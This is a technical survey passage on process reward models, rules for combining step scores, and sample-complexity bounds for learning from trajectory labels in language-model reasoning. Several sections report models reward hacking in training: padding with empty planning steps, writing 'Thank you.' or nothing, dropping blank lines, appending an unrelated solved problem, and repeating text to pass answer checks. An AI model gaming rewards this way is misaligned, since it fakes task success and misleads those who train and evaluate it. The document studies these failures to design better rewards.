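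Adding up rewards doesn't have to favour long responses. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets each step's reward to the logarithm of the probability that the step is correct, so the rewards add up to the logarithm of the product of those probabilities. Log-probabilities are never positive, so an extra step can't raise the total. Ten empty steps total −6.9, while three sound ones total −0.3.

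The choice of rule seems to matter little for ranking finished answers. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) compared the product of the step scores with the last step's score. When each rule was used to pick the best of eight answers from four language models, average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks differed by at most one percentage point. The paper also cites earlier work that found little difference between the product and the minimum. But eight ordinary answers seldom include one made of ten empty steps, whereas a model in training can learn to produce whatever kind of response the rule overrates. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a model earns more reward without doing the task better.

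### Training on the worst step

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, argue that adding the scores is the main cause of reward hacking with process reward models. Their method, PURE, instead maximizes the expected minimum,

E[min(r₁, …, rₙ)],

where rₜ is the score of step t. Let w be the position of the worst step. PURE gives every step up to and including w a credit of r_w, and every later step a credit of 0. The reasoning is that the earlier steps led to the worst one, while the later steps contributed nothing to the minimum.

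PURE can use existing training code, which adds up rewards, because it changes the scores first. It replaces each score with

rₜ\* = rₜ · exp(−rₜ/T) / Σ exp(−rᵢ/T),

where the sum runs over all the steps and T is a temperature. The weights add up to 1, and the lowest score gets the largest weight. As T approaches 0, the worst step keeps its whole score and the others drop to 0, so the undiscounted reward-to-go is r_w up to the worst step and 0 afterwards. At the temperature Cheng and colleagues used, 0.1, scores of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.8 give rewards-to-go of 0.101, 0.101 and 0.001.

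In one example from training, a model answered a question about rotating a complex number in nine steps: three that planned the solution and six that carried it out, some of them wrongly. With a plain sum, the planning steps had rewards-to-go of +2.54, +1.57 and +0.82, and the other six were negative. An update based on these numbers would make the model more likely to plan and less likely to calculate. With the transformed scores, all nine rewards-to-go were negative, and the fifth step, which contained the first mistake, had the lowest at −0.32. These numbers leave out the baseline and use a temperature of 1.

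To compute the full advantage estimate, PURE samples eight responses to each problem. It puts each transformed score on the last token of its step, takes the reward-to-go from every token, and subtracts a baseline computed from the other seven responses. The baseline averages their rewards-to-go over token positions, dividing by the maximum length of 8,192 tokens instead of the actual length. A response whose worst step scores −0.5 and ends at token 500 contributes only about −0.03 to the average. When responses are this short, training generally makes a response more likely if its worst score is positive and less likely if it is negative. If some problems have known answers, the estimate also includes an RLOO advantage for getting the answer right.

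The credit rule is not an exact gradient of the expected minimum, and it can favour the wrong step when scores are positive. Suppose the first step scored 0.5. A second step with a score of 0.9 leaves the minimum at 0.5, while one with a score of 0.3 lowers it. The 0.9 step gets a credit of 0 because it comes after the worst step, but the 0.3 step gets a credit of 0.3. Subtracting 1 from every score doesn't change which response has the higher minimum, but it changes the credits to 0 and −0.7, so the better step gets more credit. The reward model in PURE gives negative scores to wrong steps, so the problem mainly affects choices between acceptable steps.

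An exact rule for writing the minimum as a sum would track the lowest score so far, m, and give a step with score r a reward of min(m, r) − m. This reward is 0 unless the step is the worst yet, and the rewards add up to the final minimum minus the starting value of m. The state then has to include m, just as it has to include a record of past failures under the all-success rule. Zhang describes the value of a state under PURE as the expected minimum of the future scores, which leaves m out.

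### What the experiments compared

Cheng and colleagues trained their process reward model on PRM800K, which contains human judgements of individual steps in mathematical solutions. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first mistake in a solution, it scored 57.5 against a previous best of 56.5. The hacking that followed therefore wasn't due to poor accuracy by the standards of the time.

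They then trained three base models on about 8,000 mathematics problems. One configuration used only step scores, and another used only verifiable rewards, which are 1 if the final answer matches the known answer and 0 otherwise. The third used step scores for every problem and verifiable rewards for a tenth of them. The table shows average accuracy on five benchmarks, using the best saved version of each model.

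| Base model | Before training | Step scores | Verifiable rewards | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 45.6% | 43.8% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 49.3% | 48.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.3% | 40.6% | 43.3% |

All these runs with step scores used the minimum. When the researchers used a plain sum instead, training collapsed at training step 25, with or without verifiable rewards. By training step 80, average accuracy was around 30%, down from 39.5% before training. The runs that used the minimum stayed stable for more than 200 training steps and needed about 30% as many as verifiable rewards alone to reach the same accuracy on the benchmark MATH-500.

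The 53.3% average depends heavily on one small benchmark. On AMC23, which has 40 problems, the model trained with both rewards scored 82.5%, while the models trained with either reward alone scored 60%. On the other four benchmarks, the model trained with both rewards averaged 46.0%, and the other two averaged 45.4% and 45.3%. Combining rewards produced smaller gains for the other two base models, but those gains were spread over more benchmarks.

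The collapse of training under the sum is more striking, but the comparison changes the size of the rewards as well as the rule for combining them. In the nine-step example, the first step's reward-to-go was 2.54 under the sum and −0.14 under the transformed scores. Larger rewards can destabilize training by themselves. A run with doubled step scores collapsed at training step 365, even though it used the minimum and some verifiable rewards. Testing a sum scaled down to the same range would help show whether the rule or the size of the rewards caused the collapse.

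The temperature tests also leave it unclear how much the minimum itself matters. At a temperature of 1, scores of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.8 have a transformed total of 0.46, well above the minimum of 0.1. Yet models trained at temperatures of 1 and 0.01 had the same average accuracy, 42.8%, compared with 45.6% at 0.1. At any temperature, the total is a weighted average of the scores, so it can't exceed the highest one however many steps there are. This limit may account for much of the stability.

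### Hacking that the minimum does not stop

Cheng and colleagues describe three kinds of reward hacking, each with a different cause. When step scores were summed, the model learned to plan without solving the problem. When given an expression with three trigonometric terms to compute, it wrote seven steps about which identities to use and never substituted a number. Planning steps get high scores because they contain little that could be wrong, and under a sum each one adds to the total.

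The baseline caused another kind of reward hacking. An earlier version of PURE subtracted the average step reward of the other responses at every step, so a response with more steps lost more reward. The software split responses into steps at blank lines, so the model learned to stop writing blank lines, which made the whole response one long step. Averaging over token positions instead of steps fixed this.

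With the minimum, the third kind occurred in every run that used only step scores. The model began to write "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or nothing. The reward model scores each step using only the problem and the text so far, not what follows, and it gave these openings high scores. In the run on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this began at training step 270, when the rewards rose and the share of correct answers fell sharply.

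A rule that only combines the scores of existing steps can't reliably detect a missing step. In the three-step task, an agent that stops after one good step has a minimum score of 1, the same as an agent that completes all three. The all-success rule rejects the unfinished attempt only if the scorer knows that the task has three steps. Verifiable rewards help show whether the task was completed, because an empty response doesn't contain the right answer.

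Verifiable rewards have their own weaknesses. In the run with doubled step scores, some long, repetitive responses ended with the right answer, and the program that checked answers marked them correct. Within five updates, the model was repeating itself so much that training collapsed. Using a repetition detector to give such responses a reward of 0 didn't help much, because the model switched to repeating ideas in different words, which the detector missed.

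### Padding and packing

Other ways of combining step judgements also affect how many steps a model writes. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) compared four rewards for training a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics. The one that performed worst gave 40% weight to the fraction of steps marked correct and 60% to an overall verdict on the answer. The model responded by splitting simple arithmetic into more and more steps. On one problem, its solution grew from 19 steps to 39 over 190 training steps. If a solution contains one mistake, that growth raises the fraction of correct steps from 95% to 97%.

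Another reward had the opposite effect, and the model learned to pack its whole solution into one step. This reward gave each step +1 or −1 divided by the number of steps in its response, then subtracted the average over all steps in the group. Suppose a group has two responses, one with ten correct steps worth 0.1 each and one with a single correct step worth 1. The average over the eleven steps is 0.18, so after subtraction the ten-step response totals −0.82 and the single-step response +0.82, although both are entirely correct.

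This is the same problem as in the earlier version of PURE. The total subtracted depends on how many steps remain, which the model controls, so subtracting it biases the gradient. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) notes that other studies have also found models writing many correct but unnecessary steps, or extremely few.

A reward model can output the overall verdict itself, which avoids choosing an aggregation rule. Rahman and colleagues trained a reward model to explain and judge each step before judging the final answer, then used only the final judgement as the reward. The resulting policy averaged 47.4% on six benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for one trained on known answers. On three of those benchmarks, giving the final judgement's credit only to steps that had been judged the same way raised the score from 41.1% to 44.0%. But without a penalty for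 extra steps, this method made solutions grow longer and longer.

The policy could easily exploit even the single verdict until the researchers added strict format checks. It attempted the problem, then appended an unrelated one it could already solve. The reward model judged the appended solution and gave full marks, while accuracy on MATH-500 fell almost to zero. These runs didn't combine step scores, so changing the aggregation rule couldn't have prevented the failure.

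### Rewards that cancel

The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) accepts PURE's diagnosis that a sum lets a few high-scoring steps make up for wrong ones. The rival diagnosis is that the scores measure the wrong thing, since a planning step may be correct without bringing the answer any closer. In *Rewarding Progress* (2024), Setlur and colleagues propose rewarding progress instead, defined as the change a step makes to the chance of a correct final answer.

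Let v₀ be the estimated chance of success before the first step and vₜ the estimate after step t. If the reward for step t is vₜ − vₜ₋₁, the rewards are a form of potential shaping, and the intermediate estimates cancel, so the total over n steps is vₙ − v₀. Ten empty steps that leave the estimate at 0.5 add nothing to the total. If one step raises the estimate from 0.5 to 0.8 and the next lowers it back to 0.5, their rewards are 0.3 and −0.3, so the model can't gain reward by repeatedly raising and lowering the estimate.

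Differencing requires each score to describe the whole response so far. Suppose the scores describe only the latest step and are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.8. The 0.1 is added once and subtracted once, so the mistake at the second step has no effect on the total. If each score instead estimated the chance of success, it would stay low after the mistake unless the model corrected it.

Jiaxuan Gao and colleagues proposed both differencing and clipping of step rewards in 2024. Clipping limits how much a good step can add to the total. Suppose, for example, that we subtract 0.8 from every score and set any positive result to 0. Three sound steps at 0.9 then total 0, and ten empty steps at 0.5 total −3, so padding with empty steps lowers the total instead of raising it.

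Neither method solves the problem of empty responses. Under this form of clipping, the highest possible total is 0, which a response with no steps also gets. With differencing, a reward model that wrongly assigns "Thank you." a 95% chance of being correct still gives that response a high total. Using the result of an answer check as vₙ fixes this, because the total is then the true outcome minus v₀, but it requires a known answer for every problem.

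### Using step scores only when every answer is wrong

*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) limits the influence of step scores in a different way. It samples eight responses to each problem and checks the final answers. If some are right and some are wrong, it trains on those results with ordinary GRPO and ignores the step scores. If all eight are wrong, there are no differences for GRPO to use, so VeriGate switches to the step scores.

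Problems on which every attempt fails are common. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, all eight fail 43% of the time. The 1.5-billion-parameter model in the study failed every attempt on 46% of the problems in the MATH training set at the start and on 40% after one pass through the data.

VeriGate still adds the scores. For each step, it sums the scores from that step onwards, subtracts the average of these sums over all steps in the group, and divides the result by their standard deviation. Every token in the step gets this value. The table shows the effect of the gate on the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

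| Training reward | AMC | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer check only | 15.1% | 71.1% | 39.8% |
| Product of step scores, no gate | 3.6% | 31.2% | 14.2% |
| Product of step scores, with gate | 25.3% | 71.0% | 39.6% |
| Summed step scores, no gate | 7.2% | 67.7% | 34.0% |
| Summed step scores, with gate | 27.7% | 72.1% | 41.6% |

Adding the gate improved accuracy on all three benchmarks under both rules. With the gate in place, switching between the product and the sum made much less difference. Without the gate, the product did worse than the sum, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that summation is the main cause of hacking. The product also differs from the sum in giving every token in a response the same credit. Agrawal and colleagues didn't test the minimum.

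The hacked responses are further evidence that the step scores are unreliable. Agrawal and colleagues found that wrong answers with high products of step scores tended to have more words and steps than those with low products. An additional step can't raise a product of probabilities, so the reward model was probably giving higher scores to a wordy, structured style. In a separate experiment on problems the model had consistently failed, responses after training on the product averaged 0.51 under the reward model used in training but only 0.03 under another one. After training with VeriGate, they averaged 0.20 and 0.14, respectively. Both methods got fewer than 2% of the answers right.

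VeriGate's gains over GRPO were modest. Average scores over six benchmarks rose by 3.0 percentage points for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 1.6 for a 7-billion-parameter one, which Agrawal and colleagues report as relative gains of about 20% and 12%. The larger model did nearly as well with the ungated product as with the answer check, so training on step scores doesn't always cause a collapse.

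Agrawal and colleagues prove that adding the same constant to all the summed rewards for a problem leaves VeriGate's advantages unchanged. But adding a constant to each step's score still raises the sums of longer responses by more, so this result doesn't protect against padding. If a group contains the ten empty steps and the three sound steps from the first table, the average summed reward is 2.5. Before division by the standard deviation, the first empty step has an advantage of +2.5 and the first sound step only +0.2. The gate reduces how often this can happen, but the fallback still favours long responses.

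### The minimum with different scores

Gadetsky and colleagues reran PURE's code with the minimum rule and changed only the source of the rewards. They built two process reward models from the same 14-billion-parameter language model and the same PRM800K solutions. One learned from the human step labels, while the other learned without labels, using the probabilities that the language model gave to "correct" and "incorrect" after each step. In training, this second model chose where the first mistake occurred in each of about 13 solutions at a time, and it was rewarded for choices that these probabilities supported.

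The table shows what happened when they trained policies on step scores alone, for up to 532 steps.

| Policy | Reward model with human labels | Reward model without labels |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Hacked within 50 steps | No hacking |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Hacked after several hundred steps | No hacking |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Hacked at about step 30 | Hacked at about step 100 |

With the rule held fixed, the choice of scores determined whether the two mathematics models became hacked and affected the kind of hacking in the third model. With human labels, Qwen2.5-7B ended up writing empty or meaningless responses, while without them it wrote one sensible step and stopped. Adding verifiable rewards for 10% of the problems, which had worked for PURE, didn't reliably prevent hacking with either reward model.

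These results contradict PURE's claim that hacking is inevitable with step scores alone, and they favour the view that the scores are the deeper problem. They don't show that more accurate scores would prevent hacking, because the reward model trained without labels averaged about 48 on ProcessBench, against 57.5 for PURE's reward model, whose runs on step scores alone all ended in hacking. Gadetsky and colleagues suggest that learning without labels may have kept the model from overfitting to patterns in the human judgements, or that training it by reinforcement learning instead of on fixed labels may explain the difference.

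The rerun used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, twice what PURE used for step scores alone, and its labelled reward model was larger than PURE's and had a different starting point. These differences could explain why hacking appeared within 50 steps on Qwen2.5-Math-7B instead of at step 270. They don't explain the difference between the two reward models, which Gadetsky and colleagues tested with identical settings. Their main experiments all use the minimum, so it is unclear whether a plain sum of the label-free scores would also be stable.

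## How many trajectory labels are needed to learn the objective

Labeling a whole trajectory usually takes less work than labeling each of its steps, but it gives the learner less information. The learner can make up for this with more trajectories, and how many more depends mainly on the rule that combines the steps. The number grows as a power of the number of steps, H, if the rule is a sum, but it can double with every extra step under the all-success rule.

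Most of the theory concerns offline learning, in which the learner gets a fixed set of n trajectories from a data policy μ and must find a good policy without acting in the environment itself. The usual question is how large n must be for the learner's policy to have an expected score within ε of the best policy's.

### Coverage of steps and coverage of trajectories

A learner can't judge behaviour that its data doesn't contain. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, distinguish two ways to measure how well the data covers a policy π. State-action coverage compares how often π and μ reach each combination of state and action, and takes the largest ratio:

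C = max P(π reaches (s, a)) / P(μ reaches (s, a)).

Trajectory coverage takes the largest ratio over whole trajectories instead. In both cases, a larger number means worse coverage.

Suppose μ does each step well with probability 0.8, π does every step well, and the state is the number of steps completed. The largest ratio for a single step is 1/0.8, or 1.25, regardless of the task's length. For whole trajectories, the largest ratio is about 2 with three steps and 87 with 20. If μ instead chooses between a good and a bad action with equal probability, the largest ratio is 2 for a single step and more than a million for a 20-step trajectory.

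With step labels, state-action coverage is usually enough. The learner estimates the reward of each state and action separately, and an error counts at most C times as much under π as in the data. With totals, the learner's predictions are only known to be accurate for whole trajectories from μ. Predicting anything about π therefore seems to require trajectory coverage, and most earlier bounds for learning from preferences without a separate reward model did depend on it.

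### Step rewards from totals

Jia and colleagues prove that state-action coverage is also enough when only each trajectory's total reward is observed, as long as that total is the sum of the per-step rewards. Their method splits the data in half and uses least squares on the first half to find the reward function r̂ whose sums come closest to the observed totals. It then uses r̂ to label each step in the second half, and passes the labeled data to any offline algorithm that expects per-step rewards.

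Suppose there are K candidate reward functions, the true one is among them, and totals lie between 0 and 1. With high probability, the value of π computed from r̂ then differs from its true value by at most a constant times

H^(3/2) · √(C log K / n).

Reducing this error to ε takes on the order of H³C log K / ε² trajectories. Doubling the number of steps H multiplies the number of trajectories by eight if C and K stay the same.

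The result is surprising because errors in the per-step rewards can cancel in the sum. If the estimated reward r̂ is too high by 0.2 at the first step and too low by 0.2 at the second, every total in the data is right, but the errors might no longer cancel under a policy that changes only the second step.

The proof shows that this can't happen much at states that μ visits often. Suppose μ reaches a state s by two equally common routes, and r̂ is 0.2 too high on one and 0.2 too low on the other. What happens after s doesn't depend on the route, because the state is Markov. If r̂ has an error of e on the rest of the trajectory, the total error is e + 0.2 half the time and e − 0.2 the other half. The mean squared error is e² + 0.04, so r̂ can't fit the totals well. A good fit therefore requires nearly equal errors on all common routes into s.

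The error built up before s then depends only on s, so it is a form of potential shaping and does no harm. Larger errors can remain at states that μ rarely visits, but π visits those states at most C times as often as μ does.

The method fixes r̂ before it searches for a policy, so the data has to cover every policy the search might produce. Otherwise, the search could return a policy that leads to states where r̂ is too high. Jia and colleagues also give a more cautious version that only needs the data to cover the best policy.

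Jia and colleagues conclude that if step labels work better than outcome labels in practice, the likely reason is the algorithms and not a lack of information in the outcomes. This conclusion is much weaker for language models that treat each token as an action. The state is the whole text so far, so each final state belongs to a single trajectory, and state-action coverage is no better than trajectory coverage. They acknowledge this when they discuss DPO. Their bounds help more in areas such as robotics, where many histories lead to the same state.

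### Advantages and Q-values as step rewards

Developers who have only outcome labels often create step rewards from the rollouts of some policy μ, as in Math-Shepherd. The success rate of rollouts after a step estimates μ's Q-value, and subtracting the success rate before the step estimates the advantage. Jia and colleagues prove that using the exact advantages of any policy μ as rewards leaves the best policy unchanged, but using μ's Q-values can change which policy is best.

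The proof for advantages relies on an identity called the performance difference lemma. If J is the expected return of a policy, then

J(π) − J(μ) = the expected sum of μ's advantages along the trajectories of π.

Since J(μ) is the same whatever π is, the policy that maximizes the summed advantages also maximizes the true return.

To see how Q-values can fail, suppose the agent chooses at the first of three steps between earning 1 immediately and 0.6 at the last step, and μ selects each option with probability 1/2.

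| Choice | True rewards | Q-values | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 now | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | +0.2, 0, 0 |
| 0.6 later | 0, 0, 0.6 | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | −0.2, 0, 0 |

The Q-values add up to 1.8 for waiting and 1 for the better choice, because the sum for waiting counts the delayed reward three times. The summed advantages favour the better choice by 0.4, the true difference in return. Adding up each step's estimated chance of success is the same mistake as adding up Q-values, and it lets ten empty steps outscore a short, sound solution.

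Although any policy μ will do in theory, some are much more useful than others. If μ almost never succeeds, most of its advantages are close to 0, and it takes a lot of rollouts to tell them apart.

### The price of a single label

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, give more exact bounds for sums. They assume each step's reward is between 0 and 1, so the total over H steps can reach H. Each trajectory's label is a noisy number between 0 and H that equals the true total on average.

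The OPAC algorithm fits a reward function and a critic together. Among the pairs that fit the data well, it favors those under which the current policy scores low relative to the data policy. This pessimism keeps the policy from exploiting errors where data is scarce, so the data only has to cover the best policy. Ignoring logarithmic factors, OPAC needs on the order of H⁴C/ε² trajectories.

Ren and Xie also prove that, in general, no algorithm can succeed with fewer than order H⁴/ε² labels, even when C is 2. In the task they use for the proof, one of two actions at each step earns (1 + Δ)/2 and the other earns (1 − Δ)/2, and earlier actions have no effect on later steps. The data policy chooses each action with equal probability. The label is H with probability equal to the trajectory's total reward divided by H, and 0 otherwise.

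A rough calculation explains the fourth power. To keep the total loss below ε, the learner has to detect a difference of about ε/H between the two actions at each step. The label has a standard deviation of about H/2, so an average over n trajectories is off by about H/√n. This error falls to ε/H when n is about H⁴/ε².

The noise in the label therefore matters a lot, and a label that is either 0 or H is the worst case. If the label were instead a sum of H independent, noisy step rewards, its standard deviation would be about √H/2, and the same calculation would give H³/ε². With a separate noisy label for each step, it would give H²/ε².

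On the task in Ren and Xie's proof, step labels would need only about H²/ε² trajectories, and a single label per trajectory raises that number by a factor of H², which is 400 for a 20-step task. Ren and Xie conclude that the factor is only H because they compare their result with an earlier lower bound for step labels, of order H³/ε², that comes from a different task.

Both bounds describe how n grows and shouldn't be read as actual trajectory counts. The constant in the lower bound is so small that for H = 20 and ε = 1 the bound is less than one trajectory. The upper bound leaves out the logarithm of the number of candidate reward functions. In this task that logarithm is proportional to H, so the bounds match less closely than they appear to.

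The two papers' bounds also use different scales. An error of 1 on totals from 0 to 20 is equivalent to an error of 0.05 on totals from 0 to 1. The table gives each bound on both scales, assuming constant coverage and omitting logarithmic factors.

| Bound | Totals from 0 to H | Totals from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues, enough to evaluate a policy | H⁵/ε² | H³/ε² |
| Ren and Xie, enough to find a good policy | H⁴/ε² | H²/ε² |
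| Step labels, at least | H³/ε² | H/ε² |

When both bounds are put on the same scale, the newer one is smaller by a factor of H, partly because Ren and Xie use a tighter version of the argument about cancelling errors.

### Preferences instead of totals

OPAC also works with comparisons between two trajectories if the judge follows the Bradley-Terry model. The only change to the algorithm is that the usual preference loss replaces least squares. Ren and Xie show that the leading term of the bound stays the same except for constants that depend on the preference model.

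These constants can be enormous. Write γ for the judge's sensitivity, so that the log-odds of a choice are γ times the difference in total reward. The number of comparisons in the bound is multiplied by 1 + 1/α, where

1/α = 2(1 + e^(γH))² / (γ² e^(γH)).

With γ = 1, 1/α is about 44 for 3 steps, 44,000 for 10 and 970 million for 20. It grows this fast because a judge who almost always prefers the better trajectory reveals little about how much better it is.

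The bound assumes that every pair could be this uninformative, so it may greatly overstate the number of labels needed when most pairs are close. The constant grows more slowly if the judge is less sensitive on longer tasks. If γ = 1/H, the log-odds between the best and worst possible trajectories are always 1, and 1/α is about 10H², so the bound is of order H⁶/ε² at constant coverage. Ren and Xie don't give a matching lower bound for preferences. Jia and colleagues get a similar exponential factor and argue that it is fundamental to the Bradley-Terry model.

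### The all-success rule as a combination lock

Ren and Xie prove that the polynomial bounds don't hold for the all-success rule. Suppose each of H steps has one good and one bad action, the learner isn't told which is which, and the label is 1 only if every action was good. The data policy again picks each action with probability 1/2. The state-action coverage of the best policy is still 2, but only one trajectory in 2^H gets a label of 1.

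The proof compares two tasks with different sequences of good actions. A trajectory gets a different label in the two tasks only if it matches one of these sequences exactly. The chance that any of the n trajectories does so is at most 2n/2^H. If none does, the data is the same for both tasks, and the learner can't tell them apart. It then has to choose a policy that gives at least one step no more than a 50% chance of being right in one of the tasks, which loses at least half the possible score. From this, Ren and Xie show that for at least one task, the expected loss is no less than

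¼ (1 − n · 2^(1−H)).

With 2^(H−2) trajectories, this is still 1/8. For a 20-step task, that is 262,144 trajectories, and the chance that any of them succeeds is only 22%. The difficulty comes from the information the label leaves out. With exact step labels, a single trajectory would be enough, because each label shows whether the action was the good one. With an exact count of the good steps in each trajectory, 20 suitably varied trajectories would be enough to identify all 20 good actions.

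The number of labels needed also depends on how good the data policy is. The table shows the average number of trajectories needed to get the first success if each step is good with the same probability, independently of the other steps.

| Chance that a step is good | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,048,576 | about 10³⁰ |
| 80% | 87 | 4.9 billion |
| 90% | 8 | about 37,600 |
| 99% | 1.2 | 2.7 |

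A model that already gets most steps right produces successful attempts to learn from, even on fairly long tasks. The exponential bound matters most for problems where every attempt fails.

The all-success rule becomes a sum if the state records whether any step has been bad, but the polynomial bounds still don't apply, because the learner doesn't know which actions are bad and so can't compute this record. It could put the whole sequence of actions into the state instead, but state-action coverage would then be as bad as trajectory coverage, 2^H.

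### Information lost in the label and in the recursion

Ren and Xie use two coefficients to identify rules that are easier to learn. The first, κ, measures how much information about the step rewards is missing from the label. It is the largest value that the following ratio takes over all pairs of candidate reward functions. The numerator is the average squared difference between the two functions at each step, summed over the steps. The denominator is the average squared difference between their trajectory scores. Both averages are over the data.

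For the all-success rule with coin-toss data, two reward functions that disagree about every action differ by 1 at each step, so the numerator of κ is H. Their trajectory scores differ on only two of the 2^H trajectories, so κ is at least H × 2^(H−1), which is about 10.5 million for 20 steps.

The second coefficient, χ, measures what is lost when the learner works backwards from the end, as most reinforcement learning algorithms do. The learner computes a target for each step by combining the step's reward with the expected value of the later steps. Under the all-success rule, it multiplies the two. If the chance of completing the remaining steps is 0.1, changing the step's reward by 1 changes the target by 0.1. χ compares squared differences, so in this case it can be as large as 100. For a sum, χ is always 1, because changing the reward changes the target by the same amount.

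When scores lie between 0 and 1, the bound for a rule like the all-success rule is of order (κH²C + χH⁴)/ε², which is polynomial in H if both coefficients are.

A task can have a large κ without being hard. Potential shaping can change the step rewards without changing any total, so κ can be infinite for a sum. Sums are still learnable, because finding a good policy doesn't require knowing the true step rewards. Ren and Xie analyse sums separately and get the bound that κ = 1 would give.

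Their theory for other rules also requires each target to be affine in the continuation value v, meaning that it has the form

a(r) · v + b(r),

where r is the step's reward and the multiplier a(r) is between 0 and 1. The learner replaces an uncertain future with its average, and this gives the right answer for every possible future only if the rule is affine in v. Suppose the current step scores 0.5 and the rest of the trajectory is equally likely to score 0 or 1.

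| Rule | True expected score | Score computed from the average future |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Product | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Minimum | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The bound doesn't cover the minimum, which fails the test. Learning the minimum from outcomes is no easier than learning the all-success rule, because the two are identical when every step scores 0 or 1. With graded scores, a single step that always scores 0 keeps the minimum at 0 whatever the other steps score, so the outcomes give no information about those steps.

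The affine form is the recursion of Bowling and colleagues, which adds a reward to a discounted continuation. The all-success rule satisfies their axioms but can take an exponential number of labels to learn. So even when a preference can be written in terms of per-step rewards, a learner may not be able to find those rewards from trajectory labels.

The affine form isn't enough for the bound to apply, either. Ren and Xie also require the multiplier to change smoothly, but in a game that ends at the first reward of 0 or less, it jumps from 1 to 0. In their ten-step example, an agent that earns 1, 1 and −1 before the game ends has the same total as one that earns 0.1 at every step, so the label doesn't distinguish failure at the third step from slow, steady progress.

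### When the learner collects its own data

Under the all-success rule, a learner gains little from being able to act in the environment and choose what to try next. Each failed attempt rules out one of the 2²⁰ action sequences, so a learner that never repeats itself still needs about 524,000 attempts on average to find the right one. If the label is an exact sum, the learner can change one action at a time and see whether the total rises, which takes 21 attempts.

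Ren and Xie describe research on online learners that receive one reward per episode, including work by Efroni, Merlis and Mannor in 2021. This research mostly covers tasks with few enough states to list in a table, or with a linear structure. For more general settings, they cite a 2025 paper by Fan Chen, Zeyu Jia, Alexander Rakhlin and Tengyang Xie. The number of trajectories its algorithm needs is of order H³/ε² times a coverage coefficient. The H³ isn't directly comparable with the H⁴ for offline learning, because the two bounds use different measures of coverage. The same paper proves that learning from outcomes can be exponentially harder than learning from step labels.

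### Labels on segments

Labelling segments is a compromise between labelling steps and labelling whole trajectories. Suppose we cut each trajectory in the 20-step combination lock into equal segments, and a judge marks a segment as a success if all its steps were good, regardless of the other segments. The learner knows all the good actions after each segment has succeeded at least once.

| Segment length | Labels per trajectory | Average trajectories needed | Total labels |
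|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |
| 10 | 2 | about 1,500 | about 3,100 |
| 5 | 4 | about 66 | about 260 |
| 2 | 10 | about 11 | about 110 |

Dividing each trajectory into a few segments and labeling each one removes most of the difficulty of learning the objective, and reduces the total number of labels. If each label is all-or-nothing, dividing 20-step trajectories into five-step segments cuts the number of trajectories needed to about a sixteenth. Each trajectory then has four labels, so the total number of labels falls to about a quarter. The gain is smaller when each label is a sum of per-step rewards.

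This only works if the judge can assess a segment by itself. A middle section of a proof may depend on definitions from the beginning, and if the judge has to read everything before it, labelling segments may take almost as much work as labelling every step.

### Where to put step labels

In *The Critical Horizon*, Emadi (2026) studies how far apart such checks can be in processes ranging from semiconductor production to chains of reasoning. Emadi groups situations that are equivalent for the task into abstract states, such as all the texts that establish the same mathematical claims. Different abstract states can lead to the same next one, so each step weakens the evidence about what came before.

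Let Δ² be a measure of how different the abstract states are after a good and a bad version of step t. (It is the chi-squared divergence between their distributions.) If at most a fraction η of this difference survives each later step, then at most η^(H−t)Δ² is left in the outcome. The number of outcome labels needed to tell the good version from the bad one is at least of order

1 / (η^(H−t) Δ²).

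With n labels, a learner can evaluate steps only up to about ln(nΔ²)/ln(1/η) steps before the end, a distance Emadi calls the critical horizon. With a million labels, Δ² = 0.1 and η = 0.9, the horizon is about 110 steps. Doubling the number of labels adds only 6.6 steps. Lowering η to 0.7 reduces the horizon to about 32 steps. Running more attempts from the same starting point has limited value, because attempts whose outcomes have a correlation of ρ are together worth at most 1/ρ independent attempts.

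A step label partway through a trajectory gives new evidence about the steps just before it, so the step furthest from the next label is the hardest to evaluate. Emadi shows that even spacing best limits this worst case when every step blurs the evidence equally. When some steps blur it more than others, the best schedule places each label as far from the last as the evidence allows. With 1,000 trajectories and a Δ² of 0.1, the formula allows labels to be about 43 steps apart where η is 0.9, but only about 12 steps apart where η is 0.7.

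To keep the number of trajectories polynomial in H, the gaps can grow no faster than in proportion to log H, so each trajectory needs at least on the order of H/log H labels. Very long trajectories therefore need almost as many labels per step as shorter ones. This doesn't contradict the result of Jia and colleagues because, as Emadi notes, their bounds require good coverage, and coverage gets exponentially worse with length in this setting.

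A step that is hard to evaluate from outcomes may also have little effect on them. If later steps usually correct an early mistake, ignoring it does little harm. But if the agent usually fails later anyway, the early mistake starts to matter once the later steps improve. Outcome labels, which were enough to improve the end of the task, might then become more informative about its beginning.

### What the bounds assume

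All the positive results assume that the true reward function is among the candidates. If it isn't, more labels only bring the learner closer to the best of the wrong candidates, as happens when a sum is fitted to all-success judgements. A larger class of reward functions is more likely to include the right one, but the number of labels needed grows in proportion to the logarithm of the class's size. The bounds for OPAC also assume that the critic can represent the values that each candidate reward function implies.

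Ren and Xie also assume that the learner knows the rule that combines the steps. Someone who compares two transcripts rarely states such a rule, and may not have a fixed one. Trajectory labels alone may not be enough to identify the rule. For example, if every attempt at a problem fails, a product and a minimum fit the labels equally well.

Coverage is hard to check because calculating it for the best policy requires knowing what that policy does. It can also be much worse than an average over the data suggests. If the best policy always takes an action that the data policy takes 1% of the time in the same situation, C is at least 100, and the bound for a sum grows by the same factor.

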